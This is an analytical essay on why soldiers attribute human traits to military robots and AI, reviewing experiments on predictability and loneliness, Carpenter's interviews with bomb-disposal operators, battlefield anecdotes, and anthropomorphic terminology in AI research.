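In each of these experiments, the machines or their descriptions differed between conditions. An unpredictable machine might therefore seem human even to people who have no wish to predict it. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* describes one way this could happen: unpredictable behaviour makes an agent look autonomous, and because autonomy is characteristic of humans, people then think of other human traits. On that account, a robot that moves out of step with a person should seem more human than one that keeps in step, whatever the person wants from it.

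Showing that the motive matters requires changing the observer while keeping the machine the same, as Waytz and colleagues did in their fifth study. Of their six studies, this one comes closest to a soldier's position. Sixty-three people from a university watched six short videos of a robot called R1. In five of them, the robot put dishes away, tried to switch on a broken vacuum cleaner, picked up blocks, took a beer from a refrigerator and cleared a table. In the sixth, a person hit it. Each video stopped before the action ended, and a line of text gave two possible endings, such as R1 putting the dishes in the drawers or on the counter.

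The control group just read the two endings. The other group had to predict which one was correct, and knew beforehand that each correct prediction would earn them a dollar on top of the basic $4. Everyone then rated R1 from 1 to 7 on five human traits: a mind of its own, intentions, desires, consciousness and emotions. Mixed in with these questions, they also rated how good-looking, useful, durable, efficient and strong it was. Participants saw how the videos ended only after giving their ratings, so whether their predictions were right cannot have affected their answers.

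Those who had to predict gave R1 an average rating of 2.20 for human traits, compared with 1.65 in the control group. The gap is a little over half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread within a group (d = .56). The estimate is rough because the experiment had so few people. The paper's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 1.05 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to one nearly twice as large as the one observed.

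Both groups watched the same robot do the same things, so its behaviour cannot explain the difference. This makes the study the most important of the six for Johnson's argument, but it has three weaknesses when applied to soldiers.

The experimenters combined the prediction task with payment so that participants would care about predicting. No group made predictions without pay, so we can't tell how much the dollar added. This matters for Johnson's argument, which depends on the stakes having an effect. If the prediction task produced the whole effect, a soldier who guesses a supply vehicle's route on a training ground would attribute human traits to it as much as one who does so under fire. The payment also may not have changed people's motives much. Asked how much they cared about predicting R1, the paid group averaged 4.96 and the control group 4.22, a difference that just missed the usual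 threshold for statistical significance.

The task itself may have prompted participants to explain the robot in human terms. After the video of a person hitting R1, the two options were that the robot would "strike back" or retract. Both groups read these options, but only one had to choose between them, and it is hard to predict whether a robot will hit back without wondering whether it minds being hit. A pilot who has to guess whether a drone will turn left or right isn't prompted to wonder what the drone feels.

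It is also unclear whether the effect was confined to human traits. The people who made predictions rated R1 somewhat higher on the other five questions too, at 4.49 against 4.15. Waytz and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant on its own. But the effect would be specific to human traits only if the rise of 0.55 points in those ratings was reliably larger than the rise of 0.34 in the others, and they found no significant interaction of that kind. People with money at stake may have watched R1 more closely and come away more impressed with it in general.

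The gadget experiment partly addresses this objection, because ratings of mind rose while ratings of attractiveness and efficiency fell. But it varied the gadgets' behaviour, not people's motives. Neither experiment alone shows both that a need to predict raises ratings of mind and that the rise is specific to mind, so the argument depends on combining their results.

### When the machine is out of the user's hands

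The gadget experiment also varied the owner's control along with predictability. The owner of the predictable Clocky can program it, while the owner of the unpredictable one has no say in what it does. To check that the descriptions had worked, the experimenters asked participants how far they could control each gadget. The ratings were 5.11 for the predictable gadgets and 2.85 for the unpredictable ones. The difference in mind ratings may therefore come from a lack of control as much as from a lack of predictability.

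Military machines are often predictable without being controllable, or the reverse. A missile that nobody can recall after launch may follow its programmed course exactly, so its crew can predict its path but not change it. The operator of a bomb-disposal robot controls every movement, but a slack track makes the robot drift in ways that are hard to predict. Soldiers still see personalities in such robots, so a lack of control cannot be the only reason people attribute human traits to machines.

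The need to predict a machine may still be one reason people attribute human traits to it. Barrett and Johnson (2003) had people watch marbles that moved as if alive. According to the summary by Waytz and colleagues, people who had no control over the marbles used language that implied intentions more often than those who did. This was the study's only measure, and Waytz and colleagues object that participants without control may simply have had more to say about the marbles.

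In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants judged two dogs, one of which other people had rated as less predictable. Participants saw the less predictable dog as more human-like, though the dogs may also have differed in other respects, such as attractiveness. Participants with a strong general desire for control saw both dogs as more human-like than other participants did. If this second result carries over to machines, two operators of the same drone could describe it quite differently because one has a stronger desire for control. In two papers in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* (2025 and 2026), Dayle David and co-authors consider whether people anthropomorphize to cope with a lack of control.

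Expecting to deal with a machine also seems to matter. In 2011 Eyssel and colleagues varied whether people expected to interact with a robot and how predictable its behaviour was. People who expected to deal with an unpredictable robot attributed more human traits to it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) lists this study among five papers, published between 2010 and 2019, that link the need to predict with the attribution of mind, so the idea doesn't depend on one laboratory. The experiment also resembles an ordinary military situation, in which a recruit hears that a new vehicle they will soon work with is erratic.

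Eyssel and colleagues also found that people accepted the unpredictable robot more readily, but participants in the gadget experiment found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive, even though they saw more mind in them. Waytz and colleagues suggest that the reaction depends on what the thing is for. People may enjoy a pet with a mind of its own but resent a tool that has one. Most military machines are tools, so soldiers may attribute the most intention to the ones they like least. If so, researchers who look only for affection would miss much of the habit. In a survey that Waytz and colleagues cite, 79% of people scolded their computers when the machines failed to comply, and 73% cursed them.

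### Feeling able to predict

If people attribute human traits to things because they need to predict them, doing so should satisfy that need. Waytz and colleagues tested this in their last study. They showed 42 people short videos of a puppy, an expressive robot called Kismet, the alarm clock Clocky and some moving geometrical shapes. They asked each person to treat two of these as human-like and to describe the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. After writing a short essay on each, participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood it and how well they could predict what it would do.

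Participants felt they understood and could predict the things they had treated as human-like better than those they had described objectively. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation (0.13 above the average against 0.13 below) and only just statistically significant. It may partly reflect how awkward it is to write about a puppy without mentioning what it wants, since someone who struggled to do so might well report understanding puppies poorly.

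The study also measured only how confident people felt, as the paper acknowledges, and did not test whether they could predict what Clocky or the puppy would do next. People can be confident and still predict wrongly, as the soldier with the supply vehicle did before it drove into the flooded track.

*The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* concludes that the relation may run in both directions. Unpredictable behaviour leads people to see a mind, and seeing one makes the behaviour seem more predictable. This makes surveys of soldiers hard to interpret. An operator may call a robot stubborn when it keeps stopping for no apparent reason, then come to find it predictable because "stubborn" seems to explain the stops. If the operator tells a researcher months later that the robot is both stubborn and quite predictable, the answer could be mistaken for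 evidence against the theory.

### Opacity and unpredictability

Johnson's argument starts from opacity, but the experiments are about unpredictability, and a machine can have either without the other. Suppose a learned system on a patrol vehicle detects gunfire and points a camera at the source. The system is opaque because nobody can say which features of the sound it uses, but after 500 correct alarms the crew can predict what it will do when someone shoots. A convoy planner that picks one of four routes with a random number is transparent, since any clerk can read the program in a minute, but nobody can predict which route it will pick next.

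Waytz and colleagues didn't vary opacity. People who read about Clocky knew equally little about its inner workings in both versions, and Asimo's visitors never learned how it produced its answers. How well visitors said they could understand the robot's "thought process" had almost no relation to how predictable they found it (a correlation of .04). The researchers, who had not expected this, suggest that some visitors may have taken the question to be about computer programming, or that understanding and predictability are distinct here.

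One reply is that not knowing how a machine works is unsettling enough to prompt anthropomorphism, even if the machine does nothing surprising. *Exploring the balance between functionality and aesthetics*, an article on service robots, takes this view, listing unknown or unobservable causal mechanisms alongside novelty and unexpected behaviour as sources of uncertainty that increase anthropomorphism. If that is right, opacity supports Johnson's argument directly. Testing it would require an experiment in which the machine behaves identically for everyone but only some people are told how it works.

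A better reply is that an opaque system can be predictable for a long time and then become unpredictable without warning, because opacity makes it hard to know how far a good record extends. The crew of the patrol vehicle can predict the gunfire detector in the places where it has worked. When they move to a town with tin roofs and narrow streets, they can't tell whether its record on those 500 alarms still applies. If they knew that the system relied on echoes, they could guess that it would have trouble there. A good record misled in a real case when the Anthropic model finished a 30-hour robotics task and then failed a ten-second one.

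This preserves the link between opacity and the need to predict, but it changes what Johnson should expect. Soldiers would attribute human traits to a learned system mostly after it has surprised them or when they take it somewhere new, and much less while it performs as usual. A pilot whose drone has just broken formation for no visible reason has far more to predict than a marine who fills in the same situation report in Maven every morning and gets the same result.

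### From one dollar to a life

*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a recent restatement of the theory for robots, covers both parts of the need to predict. It predicts that people will anthropomorphise an agent more if uncertainty about it makes them anxious, and also if they think it important to predict the agent. War plausibly increases both the anxiety and the importance of predicting. But only one of the six studies raised the importance of predicting, and it did so with at most six dollars. Extending its result to situations where a soldier's life is at risk means assuming that the effect keeps growing with the stakes.

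The need to predict an opaque machine might not lead people to attribute human traits to it. They have other ways to deal with a machine they can't predict, and high stakes give them a reason to use the reliable ones. A squad leader worried about an armed robot can ask the technician, read the fault log, walk well behind the robot or leave it at the base. Waytz and colleagues accept that anthropomorphism is only one of many strategies people use when they need to predict something. They cite research in which people who had lost control saw patterns in random information or turned to God as a source of order. A soldier who always starts a drone with the left hand, because it once crashed after being started with the right, is also trying to feel in control but attributes nothing human to the drone.

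Experiments by Morewedge in 2009 give Johnson some support. People were more likely to think an intentional agent had caused an event if the event was negative or unexpected, and a robot failure that hurts someone is usually both. However, the experiments did not directly measure whether people attribute intentions to a machine that has harmed them, and the squad leader still has other options if there is time for them.

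### How large the effect is

Participants in these experiments mostly denied that the machines had minds. The table gives the average ratings for human traits in the four studies that compared conditions. The percentage in brackets shows where each average falls on its scale, from 0% at the bottom to 100% at the top.

| What people judged | Weaker need to predict | Stronger need to predict |
|---|---|---|
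| Gadgets in written descriptions (1 to 7) | 1.69 (12%) | 2.02 (17%) |
| Gadgets, in the scanner (1 to 5) | 1.58 (15%) | 2.73 (43%) |
| Asimo's answers (1 to 5) | 1.26 (7%) with mostly noes, 1.57 (14%) with mostly yeses | 1.87 (22%) |
| Videos of R1 (1 to 7) | 1.65 (11%) | 2.20 (20%) |

The high figure from the scanner study comes from a single question about having "a mind of its own", a phrase people can use without meaning it literally. When researchers also asked about things like consciousness and emotions, the averages stayed in the bottom quarter of the scale. Participants with money at stake still generally thought that R1 had very little mind.

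One good reply is that an average can hide a divided group. Since some people give every machine the lowest rating, others must rate machines well above the average, and one such person in charge of a platoon's robot may be enough for the attribution to matter. Another is that people may act as if a machine had human traits, even if they would deny it on a questionnaire. *Position* (2024), a paper on exaggerated claims about AI, cites research which found that even weak, metaphorical anthropomorphism may affect how people behave towards a machine. An operator could deny that a robot feels fear and still plan a route around the places it "doesn't like". The experiments recorded ratings, not behaviour, so they can't show how often this happens.

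The samples were also small, from 23 people in the scanner to 63 in the R1 experiment, and several results only just reached significance. Significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the size of an effect, because with few participants only a large difference reaches significance. Students' politeness towards computers, which Heyselaar could not reproduce, may be one such case. The need to predict has stronger support, because differently designed experiments all found differences in the expected direction and other researchers have reported similar results, but the exact figures are too uncertain to rely on.

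### What trained operators already know

Of the argument's premises, soldiers' lack of a better model is the one that military practice can most easily change. Participants in the experiments had a few minutes with a gadget or robot that nobody had explained to them, whereas a drone operator has months of training, a manual, a list of fault codes and colleagues to ask. This difference should matter under the theory. Waytz and colleagues state in a footnote that the need to predict leads to anthropomorphism only if the thing can bring a human to mind, and that where another concept fits better, people may make sense of it by other means. A stronger need to predict could therefore lead a trained operator to check technical readings, such as battery voltage, more carefully instead of anthropomorphizing the drone.

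The defence of Johnson's premise is that this kind of training explains the hardware better than it explains the learned software. A mechanic can explain a laser scanner to an operator, but nobody can readily give a comparable explanation when a learned classifier picks the wrong target. If so, a trained operator should talk about voltages and torque when describing a robot's motors, but say "it thought" or "it got confused" when describing its choice of target. Recordings of crews at work would be a simple way to check this.

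Familiarity does not seem to be enough to stop the habit. The students in the computer survey rated the machine they used most, and they still saw more of a mind in it if it often went wrong. Most of them probably knew little about how their computers worked, and the same may be true of many soldiers who use AI software. Even experts may be at risk. *Position* argues that people who work on AI are under heavy pressure to show competence, and that by this theory such pressure encourages anthropomorphism in them as well as in laypeople. But this is an inference from the theory, like Johnson's, and knowledge of the system should make anthropomorphism less likely.

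Johnson's phrase "especially acute" implies a comparison with some other group. If that group is people who have nothing at stake, the R1 experiment gives his conclusion modest support. If it is civilians who also depend on opaque machines, such as surgeons who use robots or passengers in driverless cars, the experiments provide no evidence either way, because these people also have strong reasons to predict their machines and often have less training. If it is soldiers who use older equipment, the answer depends on how often a learned system surprises its crew. A badly made robot with simple, readable software might surprise its crew every day, and they could well attribute more human traits to it than to a learned system that hardly ever fails.

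## Isolation, danger and attachment in small units

The third factor in the theory, sociality motivation or the need for company, seems to be a better explanation for a soldier's mourning of a destroyed robot than the need to predict its behavior. A machine can provide a little company, but only to someone who sees it as somewhat human. The need to predict may explain why the soldier saw intentions in the robot while it worked, but it doesn't obviously explain the mourning, because the soldier no longer has to predict what the robot will do.

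Deployment separates soldiers from their families for months, so they seem likely to feel lonely. But it also puts them in a truck or a tent with a few colleagues whom they trust with their lives, and many civilians have less company. Experiments with civilians can test whether loneliness leads people to attribute human traits to things. It is harder to establish whether it does so in small military units, where the most detailed evidence comes from interviews with 23 Americans.

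### Loneliness and human traits

Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008) reported three studies in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*. In the first, chronically lonely people tended to see gadgets as more human. In the other two, the experimenters made some participants feel lonely. Those participants reported stronger belief in supernatural agents such as God in one study, and saw more human traits in pets in the other.

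According to Live Science's *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural*, some participants in the pet study watched a clip from *Cast Away*, in which a man is stranded alone on an island. Others watched clips from the frightening *The Silence of the Lambs* or the baseball comedy *Major League*. Fear did not have the same effect as loneliness, so bad feelings in general do not explain the result. This suggests that danger alone would not make soldiers look for company in a machine.

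Lonelier people are especially likely to call a pet thoughtful, considerate or sympathetic, according to research cited in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*. These are the traits of a good friend, which fits the idea that people want company from the pet, not just an explanation of its behaviour.

Bartz and colleagues (2016) repeated the first study with a larger sample of 178 people in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, and found the link with gadgets again. They also found that people who had been thinking about a close, supportive relationship saw gadgets as less human. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation is, because the experimenters chose who received the reminder. Attachment anxiety, which combines a strong desire for closeness with a fear of abandonment, predicted the ratings better than loneliness did. Deployment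 is an extreme case of relocation for a job, which Jennifer Bartz, who led the research, counts among the ordinary causes of disconnection, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*.

A much larger study found little or no link between loneliness and anthropomorphism. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, questioned 885 Americans online about loneliness, gadgets, pets and supernatural beings. Reviewers had approved the plan before the researchers collected any data, which left little room to select favourable results. If the true correlation were .1, a study of that size would detect it about 85% of the time. People attributed more human traits to gadgets they thought they could not control, so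 in this sample the need to predict and control explained anthropomorphism better than the need for company did.

Chambers (2024) describes the result as broadly a non-replication in the editor's assessment of the study, *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*. The published review raises one serious doubt about the result. Participants rated the gadgets very low on human traits, which may have left hardly any variation for loneliness to explain. The researchers had also reused the gadgets from 2008, which may have lost their novelty, but the reviewer pointed out that critics could equally have dismissed a study with new gadgets for departing from the original. The study did not repeat the experiments on induced loneliness, though Chambers notes that later attempts to induce it had mixed results.

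Other surveys suggest a modest link at best. Among adults surveyed for *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, loneliness correlated at .22 with how much people anthropomorphised at present and hardly at all (−.01) with how much they remembered doing so as children. This fits the idea that current loneliness matters, but loneliness accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much people currently anthropomorphised.

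Feeling connected to others may even increase the tendency to anthropomorphise robots. Hedrih (2023), in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*, describes three Chinese studies in which people who felt more connected to others saw more human traits in robots. People made to feel disconnected did not differ from the control group. No participant dealt with a real robot, so the studies provide little evidence about the effect of spending months beside one. Still, if the result holds, a close-knit squad should anthropomorphise its robot more than a lonely individual would.

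### The bomb-disposal interviews

For *The Quiet Professional*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they used every day. She advertised for anyone who had trained and worked with robots in a military field setting, offering $35 for about an hour. She posted on Facebook and LinkedIn, emailed ordnance companies, and put up flyers near bases and in veterans' hospitals. Referrals from participants, beginning with a volunteer in the local bomb-disposal community, were the best way to find people, and all 23 worked in bomb disposal.

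Twenty-two of the 23 participants were men, and 15 were in the Army. On average, they were 34 years old and had served for 13 years. Carpenter met nine of them in coffee shops and spoke to the other 14 over Skype. After a short questionnaire, she asked 12 set questions on topics including their training, how they divided tasks with the robot and how they felt about the one they had worked with longest. She did not mention naming or losing a robot in any of the 12, but she asked some participants about both in follow-up questions. Carpenter and a colleague separately sorted the transcripts into themes, and two serving bomb-disposal personnel checked the findings.

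Carpenter excluded people who had worked only with drones or fully autonomous robots, so her findings concern remotely controlled machines.

All 23 participants defined a robot as a tool, a device, a machine or something mechanical. Many also talked about their robots as if they were alive. Brady, an Army sergeant (all names are pseudonyms), called his robot Elly and coaxed it with "C'mon honey" as it took explosives apart. Wade named one Fido because he looked after it like a dog, and a colleague, Edison, named another one Ed. Connor said his team had named "every single one".

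The three men on Connor's team often slept in their truck five or six nights a week, with the robot in the aisle between them. The youngest called the robot Danielle so that he would have "a woman to cuddle with at night". After an explosion destroyed Danielle, the team voted on names for later robots, choosing from film stars and musicians.

Operators often mentioned irritation most readily. Aaron, an Army sergeant, said that if his team felt anything towards a robot, it was "anger and frustration", because robots lost contact with their controllers and sometimes spun in circles for no reason he could find. Mino doubted that one robot would be any use in a real emergency. In the remarks Carpenter quotes, both men complained about unpredictable behaviour as people complain about bad equipment, and neither said what the robot wanted.

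Losing a robot could cause several feelings at once. Jed, a Navy senior chief petty officer, described anger that someone had blown up his robot, worry that he was now closer to having to leave the truck himself, and relief that the bomb had hit the robot and not his team. He also felt "a little melancholy" about a robot that had "given its life to save you", then added that it was just a machine, and ended with "Poor little fella." Ben, in the Air Force, also felt loss, but far less than he would if a friend were wounded. After a bomb destroyed a friend's robot in Iraq, someone put up a sign at the base with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?"

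### The robot as the operator's own hands

Some operators saw the robot as part of themselves. David, a 22-year-old sergeant, called it "an extension of my hands". Simon, an experienced Marine, said a robot took on its operator's personality and that people could tell from its movements who was driving it. When Carpenter asked Jed to design the perfect bomb-disposal robot, he described a complete remote-controlled version of himself, perhaps with some bionic improvements.

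This feeling can make operators take a robot's failure personally. They told Carpenter that they sometimes blamed themselves even if the fault was mechanical, as she explained in an interview published in Lin (2016), *Relationships with Robots*. She regards this extension of the self as a form of attachment, but it needn't be anthropomorphism. Someone who recognises Simon's impatience in the way a robot moves is attributing impatience to Simon, not to the robot.

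The distinction matters for AI agents because a machine that chooses its own actions is harder to treat as an extension of one's own hands. Another participant, Omar, told manufacturers that he did not want a robot to turn itself upright after a fall unless he ordered it to. If it did so anyway, it would no longer just be carrying out his movements. He would have to explain its choices and might start to see intentions in it. Carpenter cites a 2009 experiment by Groom and colleagues which suggests that people more readily see robots as extensions of themselves when the robots look less human, so a human shape might also make this harder.

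### What the interviews can show

Carpenter reports that danger to a robot did not affect the operators' decisions. Rashad, an Army staff sergeant, said they used robots because the robots were "expendable". When Carpenter asked Brady whether he had ever hesitated to risk a robot, he said "yes and no". He would always send the robot before a person, and he did not expect to miss a particular one, since his unit had spares. But each robot had its own quirks, such as loose or tight controls, and after four months with one, he didn't want to learn another. A mechanic might be reluctant to replace a familiar lathe for the same reason.

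Interviews are good evidence of how operators talk. The same person can call a robot a tool and describe its destruction as a sacrifice, sometimes in one answer. Carpenter also found that operators used human terms like this for robots but not for their other everyday tools. Their accounts of public acts, such as painting a name on a robot's arm, are fairly easy to believe because a whole team would have seen them.

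Operators' claims about their own decisions are much weaker evidence. An operator might not notice hesitating for half a second, and one who did would have good reason not to mention it, since sparing a robot can mean risking a colleague. Members call themselves quiet professionals in the Navy bomb-disposal creed, and they may not want to admit that affection affected their work. Recruiting through acquaintances may also have produced a group with similar attitudes and shared stories. Carpenter does not report how many of the 23 participants named their robots, and she warns that the findings may not apply to bomb-disposal personnel in general.

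Robot logs could provide a better test, because researchers could compare how long crews wait before sending named and unnamed robots towards similar devices. They would have to interpret rescues carefully, however. Jeremy, an Army team leader, said that when a robot got stuck or lost its connection, someone might have to walk out and fetch it. This could look like devotion to an observer, but the team may simply need its robot back.

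The worry about such devotion is reasonable. *Saving Private Robot* (Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval, 2021) discusses the risks and advantages of anthropomorphism in teams of soldiers and artificial agents. Its title alludes to a film in which soldiers risk their lives to bring one man home. But none of the operators Carpenter quotes describes taking such a risk out of affection for a robot.

### Company, dependence and jokes

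The operators themselves gave loneliness as one reason for treating robots as alive, along with boredom, humour, the age of the team and the time they had spent with a particular robot. These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different things.

If soldiers attribute human traits to robots mainly because they need company, those with the least company should do it most. Two details support this. A young man who wanted a woman beside him named one robot Danielle, and Jed recalled that in his teams the married men's robots were male and the single men's were female. But Jed was recalling only two single men, and he hadn't thought about the pattern until Carpenter asked.

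The operators' descriptions of their teams suggest that they did not generally lack company. Simon said of anyone with a bomb-disposal patch, "they're your family", and others spoke of a brotherhood. If a reminder of one supportive relationship reduces anthropomorphism, as Bartz and colleagues found, constant contact with several supportive colleagues should reduce it too. Loneliness is therefore a poor explanation for a habit that whole teams shared, including their married members, although it can't be ruled out, since a soldier with good friends can still miss a partner.

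Robots also probably can't provide much company to bomb-disposal operators, who constantly remind themselves that the machines aren't alive by calling them tools. The World Economic Forum's *In a connected world, people are feeling lonelier* (2017) describes research showing that human-like consumer products can partly satisfy people's social needs, but that the effect disappears if someone reminds them that the product isn't alive.

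Dependence on the robots explains more of what these operators felt. Wade cared for Fido as carefully as for his teammates, keeping its batteries charged and storing it safely, because if something happened to the robot, "it was your turn". Jed's affection grew as a robot did more of the work that could have killed him. If dependence is the cause, even operators who aren't lonely would care most about the robots that have done the most dangerous work for them. They would also be angry when they lost one, since a person might have to handle the next bomb.

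But people can depend on a parachute without thinking of it as human. Jed's account suggests that the equipment must also seem to act by itself. He said a robot was unlike a hammer or a wrench because he could see it moving around, "seemingly on its own", and doing things he did not want to do himself. He had a reason to be grateful because the robot spared him danger, and its movement made it seem like something that could be thanked.

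Shared humour best explains the names. Jed served in one team that named its robots and another that did not, and he thought this was because the first team was younger, larger and fonder of pranks. He depended on robots in both teams, so dependence cannot easily explain the difference. Joking was also an established part of the work. Jed said that when a team came back safely, everyone would go over what it had done and what it might have missed, and they would start laughing once they understood what had happened. A sign accusing a man of killing his robot fits that routine and lets a team joke about a frightening event without mentioning that the bomb might have killed him.

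A joke can still affect people who don't take it literally. A recruit who joins a team where everyone calls the robot "she" will probably do so too, and may then find it natural to say that "she" dislikes stairs. The recruit could thus pick up the habit from a ritual without having depended on the robot or felt lonely. The interviews don't show whether this happens, because Carpenter spoke to each person once and did not follow new members over time.

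Judging by the interviews, humour probably produced most of the names, and dependence most of the care, anger and sadness. Loneliness may have influenced what some of the jokes were about. This interpretation rests on a small number of quoted remarks and may not hold for other units. Ukrainian crews that send ground robots forward with supplies would be a useful comparison. A crew that loses robots every week depends on them heavily but has little time to get to know any one of them, so its members might be grateful to robots in general without becoming attached to one.

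### Funerals, medals and a halted test

The best-known stories about soldiers and robots are more dramatic than anything in Carpenter's findings, and the evidence for them is thin. The story of robot funerals comes from a university press release about her research, Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*. In it, Carpenter says operators would call a destroyed robot "poor little guy", "or they'd say they had a funeral for it". The interview chapter of her dissertation describes no funeral. An operator may well have told her about one, but in the release she doesn't say who held it, where, or how seriously anyone took it.

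The story of the 21-gun salute has a weaker source. In a September 2013 update to its summary of the research, PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* attributed the story to a Reddit user called mastersterling. In the same month, the Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* opened by stating that robots had received such salutes and Purple Hearts, without naming a source for either. The Purple Heart is an American decoration for service members wounded or killed by an enemy, so any award to a robot was presumably unofficial and quite possibly a joke.

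The story of the halted test comes from a 2007 *Washington Post* article by Joel Garreau, whom Carpenter cites for press reports of operators bonding with robots. Roboticist Mark Tilden told Garreau that, in a trial, his many-legged robot cleared mines by stepping on them and lost a leg each time. When it was dragging itself along on its last leg, an Army colonel stopped the trial and called it inhumane.

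These are all anecdotes, and even if they are true, they don't all describe the same thing. A funeral could be an expression of grief, a joke or both, and the people present might disagree about which it was. The colonel had no long history with Tilden's robot and did not depend on it for his safety. He seems to have reacted to seeing something move like an injured animal, and a person can react that way without being lonely or attached to the robot.

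### Feelings and plans

The colonel responded as if the robot could suffer, while a pilot guessing about a drone wants to know what it intends. Psychologists call the capacity to feel "experience" and the capacity to plan and intend "agency". If the need for company leads soldiers to focus on a machine's feelings and the need to predict it leads them to focus on its plans, researchers could partly identify soldiers' motives from the traits they attribute to it.

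Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, tested this idea with countries instead of machines. In the first experiment, 77 Americans imagined working for a government agency that dealt with an enemy country. Some had to predict what it would do next, and the others had to form a friendly connection with it. They then ranked six of the country's capacities by how useful each was to consider for the task, with 1 as the most useful. The three capacities for agency averaged 2.40 among those who had to predict and 3.01 among those who had to make friends, while the three for experience averaged 4.60 and 3.99.

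In the second experiment, 224 people divided an imaginary $100 million between task forces that would study the enemy country's mind. Those who had to predict its actions gave about $66 million to the study of agency, compared with $60 million among those who sought friendship. A third experiment, with 306 people and China as the country, found the same kind of shift. Both groups still thought agency was more important than experience.

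In these designs, any money spent on studying plans reduced the money left for studying feelings, so the results cannot show which of the two the motive affected. The designs also measured whether people thought plans or feelings were worth considering, not whether they believed the country had them. For example, an officer may want to know whether a drone has a plan because the officer doubts that it has one.

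The fourth experiment avoided both problems. Participants suggested ways for the United States either to outsmart Iran or to find common ground with it, then separately rated Iran's capacity for agency (planning) and experience (feeling) from 1 to 7. Among the 218 who completed the task, those who looked for common ground rated Iran's capacity for feeling at 4.63, compared with 4.22 in the other group. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ratings of agency were almost identical, at 5.31 and 5.38. The desire to connect may lead people to see more feeling, but there was no sign in this experiment that the desire to predict leads them to see more planning.

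Seeking friendship may also affect what people think they owe the other side. In the experiment about China, participants finished the task and then imagined a trade war. Those who had sought friendship thought China deserved more moral concern (3.93 out of 7, compared with 3.54). Similarly, a military crew that wants to bond with its robot may also come to feel that the robot deserves protection.

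These experiments differ greatly from the situation of operators with a robot in a truck. A participant who has to make an ally of Iran isn't necessarily lonely, and a country consists of people who have plans and feelings. Waytz and Young also note that in earlier research both motives raised attributions of agency and experience together. The operators' words are hard to sort into these two categories. "Given its life" seems to credit the robot with a choice, while "poor little fella" expresses pity, and Jed said both about the same loss. The earlier experiment with the robot R1 cannot separate the two categories either, because Waytz and colleagues averaged the robot's ratings for intentions and emotions into a single score.

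## How designers, doctrine and chat interfaces supply human traits

A marine who opens GenAI.mil for the first time may not be lonely, in danger or under pressure to predict a machine. But the chatbot's makers call it intelligent, and it writes "I" in its replies. If the marine then says the chatbot "thinks" a form is wrong, the word may come from the product and its makers rather than from any of the three factors in Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory. Soldiers could pick up many of the human terms they use for machines this way. Most of the evidence is about civilian AI, and much of it is argument about language rather than experiment.

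### The engineers' vocabulary

Programmers name the parts of a program so that they can remember what each part does. The names don't affect how the program runs. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers named programs after abilities they only hoped to have built, and he called such names "wishful mnemonics". His main example was a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". The name assumes what the researcher has to show, and he may "mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it did some part of understanding.

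Suppose a naval program contains a function called ASSESS_THREAT, which divides an approaching boat's speed by its distance from the ship. An officer who sees only the name may assume that a fishing boat hurrying home would get a low score. If the function were called G0034, the officer would have to read the formula and would find nothing in it about who is on board.

Mitchell (2021) argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that researchers name tests in the same hopeful way. When programs beat human scores on tests such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were becoming better readers than people. But the tests covered narrow versions of the skills they were named after, and programs could often find the right answers using statistical shortcuts. Models have become far more capable since 2021, but a test's name still doesn't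 show what a high score on it measures.

Engineers can defend such words as shorthand for what a program actually does. David Silver, who led the research on the Go program AlphaGo, said that it didn't think it would win one match until towards the end, and the program does calculate its chance of winning. Mitchell accepts that researchers may know their programs don't think as people do, but argues that the shorthand can still unconsciously affect how human-like they take their systems to be.

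In *Anthropomorphism in AI*, Salles, Evers and Farisco (2020) examined anthropomorphism within the AI field, noting that others had already written at length about the public's tendency to see AI as human-like. Segerdahl (2020), who works at the same research centre, summarises their argument on the Ethics Blog: from the beginning, the field has described machines with words for human abilities, such as "learning" and "understanding", which emphasise the similarities between machines and people and play down the differences.

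Armed forces have used this language too. In 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. It multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights, added the results and produced a signal if the total was high enough, roughly as a nerve cell fires. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

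Watson (2019), in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes that report and argues that people have greatly exaggerated the likeness between neural networks and brains. In one of his examples, a program labeled a panda as a gibbon after changes to the photograph that were too small for a person to notice. In another, a program's prediction for a photograph of a celebrity improved after someone moved her mouth and one of her eyes.

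These programs were image classifiers from the 2010s, and some of the weaknesses Watson listed matter less now. For instance, he wrote that most networks could not learn from a single example, but today's language models can often copy a new format after seeing it once. His objection to describing machines in human terms doesn't depend on machines being weak, though. He concluded that they use a new kind of inference that "outperforms us in some ways and falls short in others".

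### Whether better words would help

Inie and colleagues (2026) suggest replacing "image recognition" with "image labelling" and "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", according to a summary by Glessmer (2026). Armed forces have long used the term "automatic target recognition", which implies more understanding than "target labelling" would.

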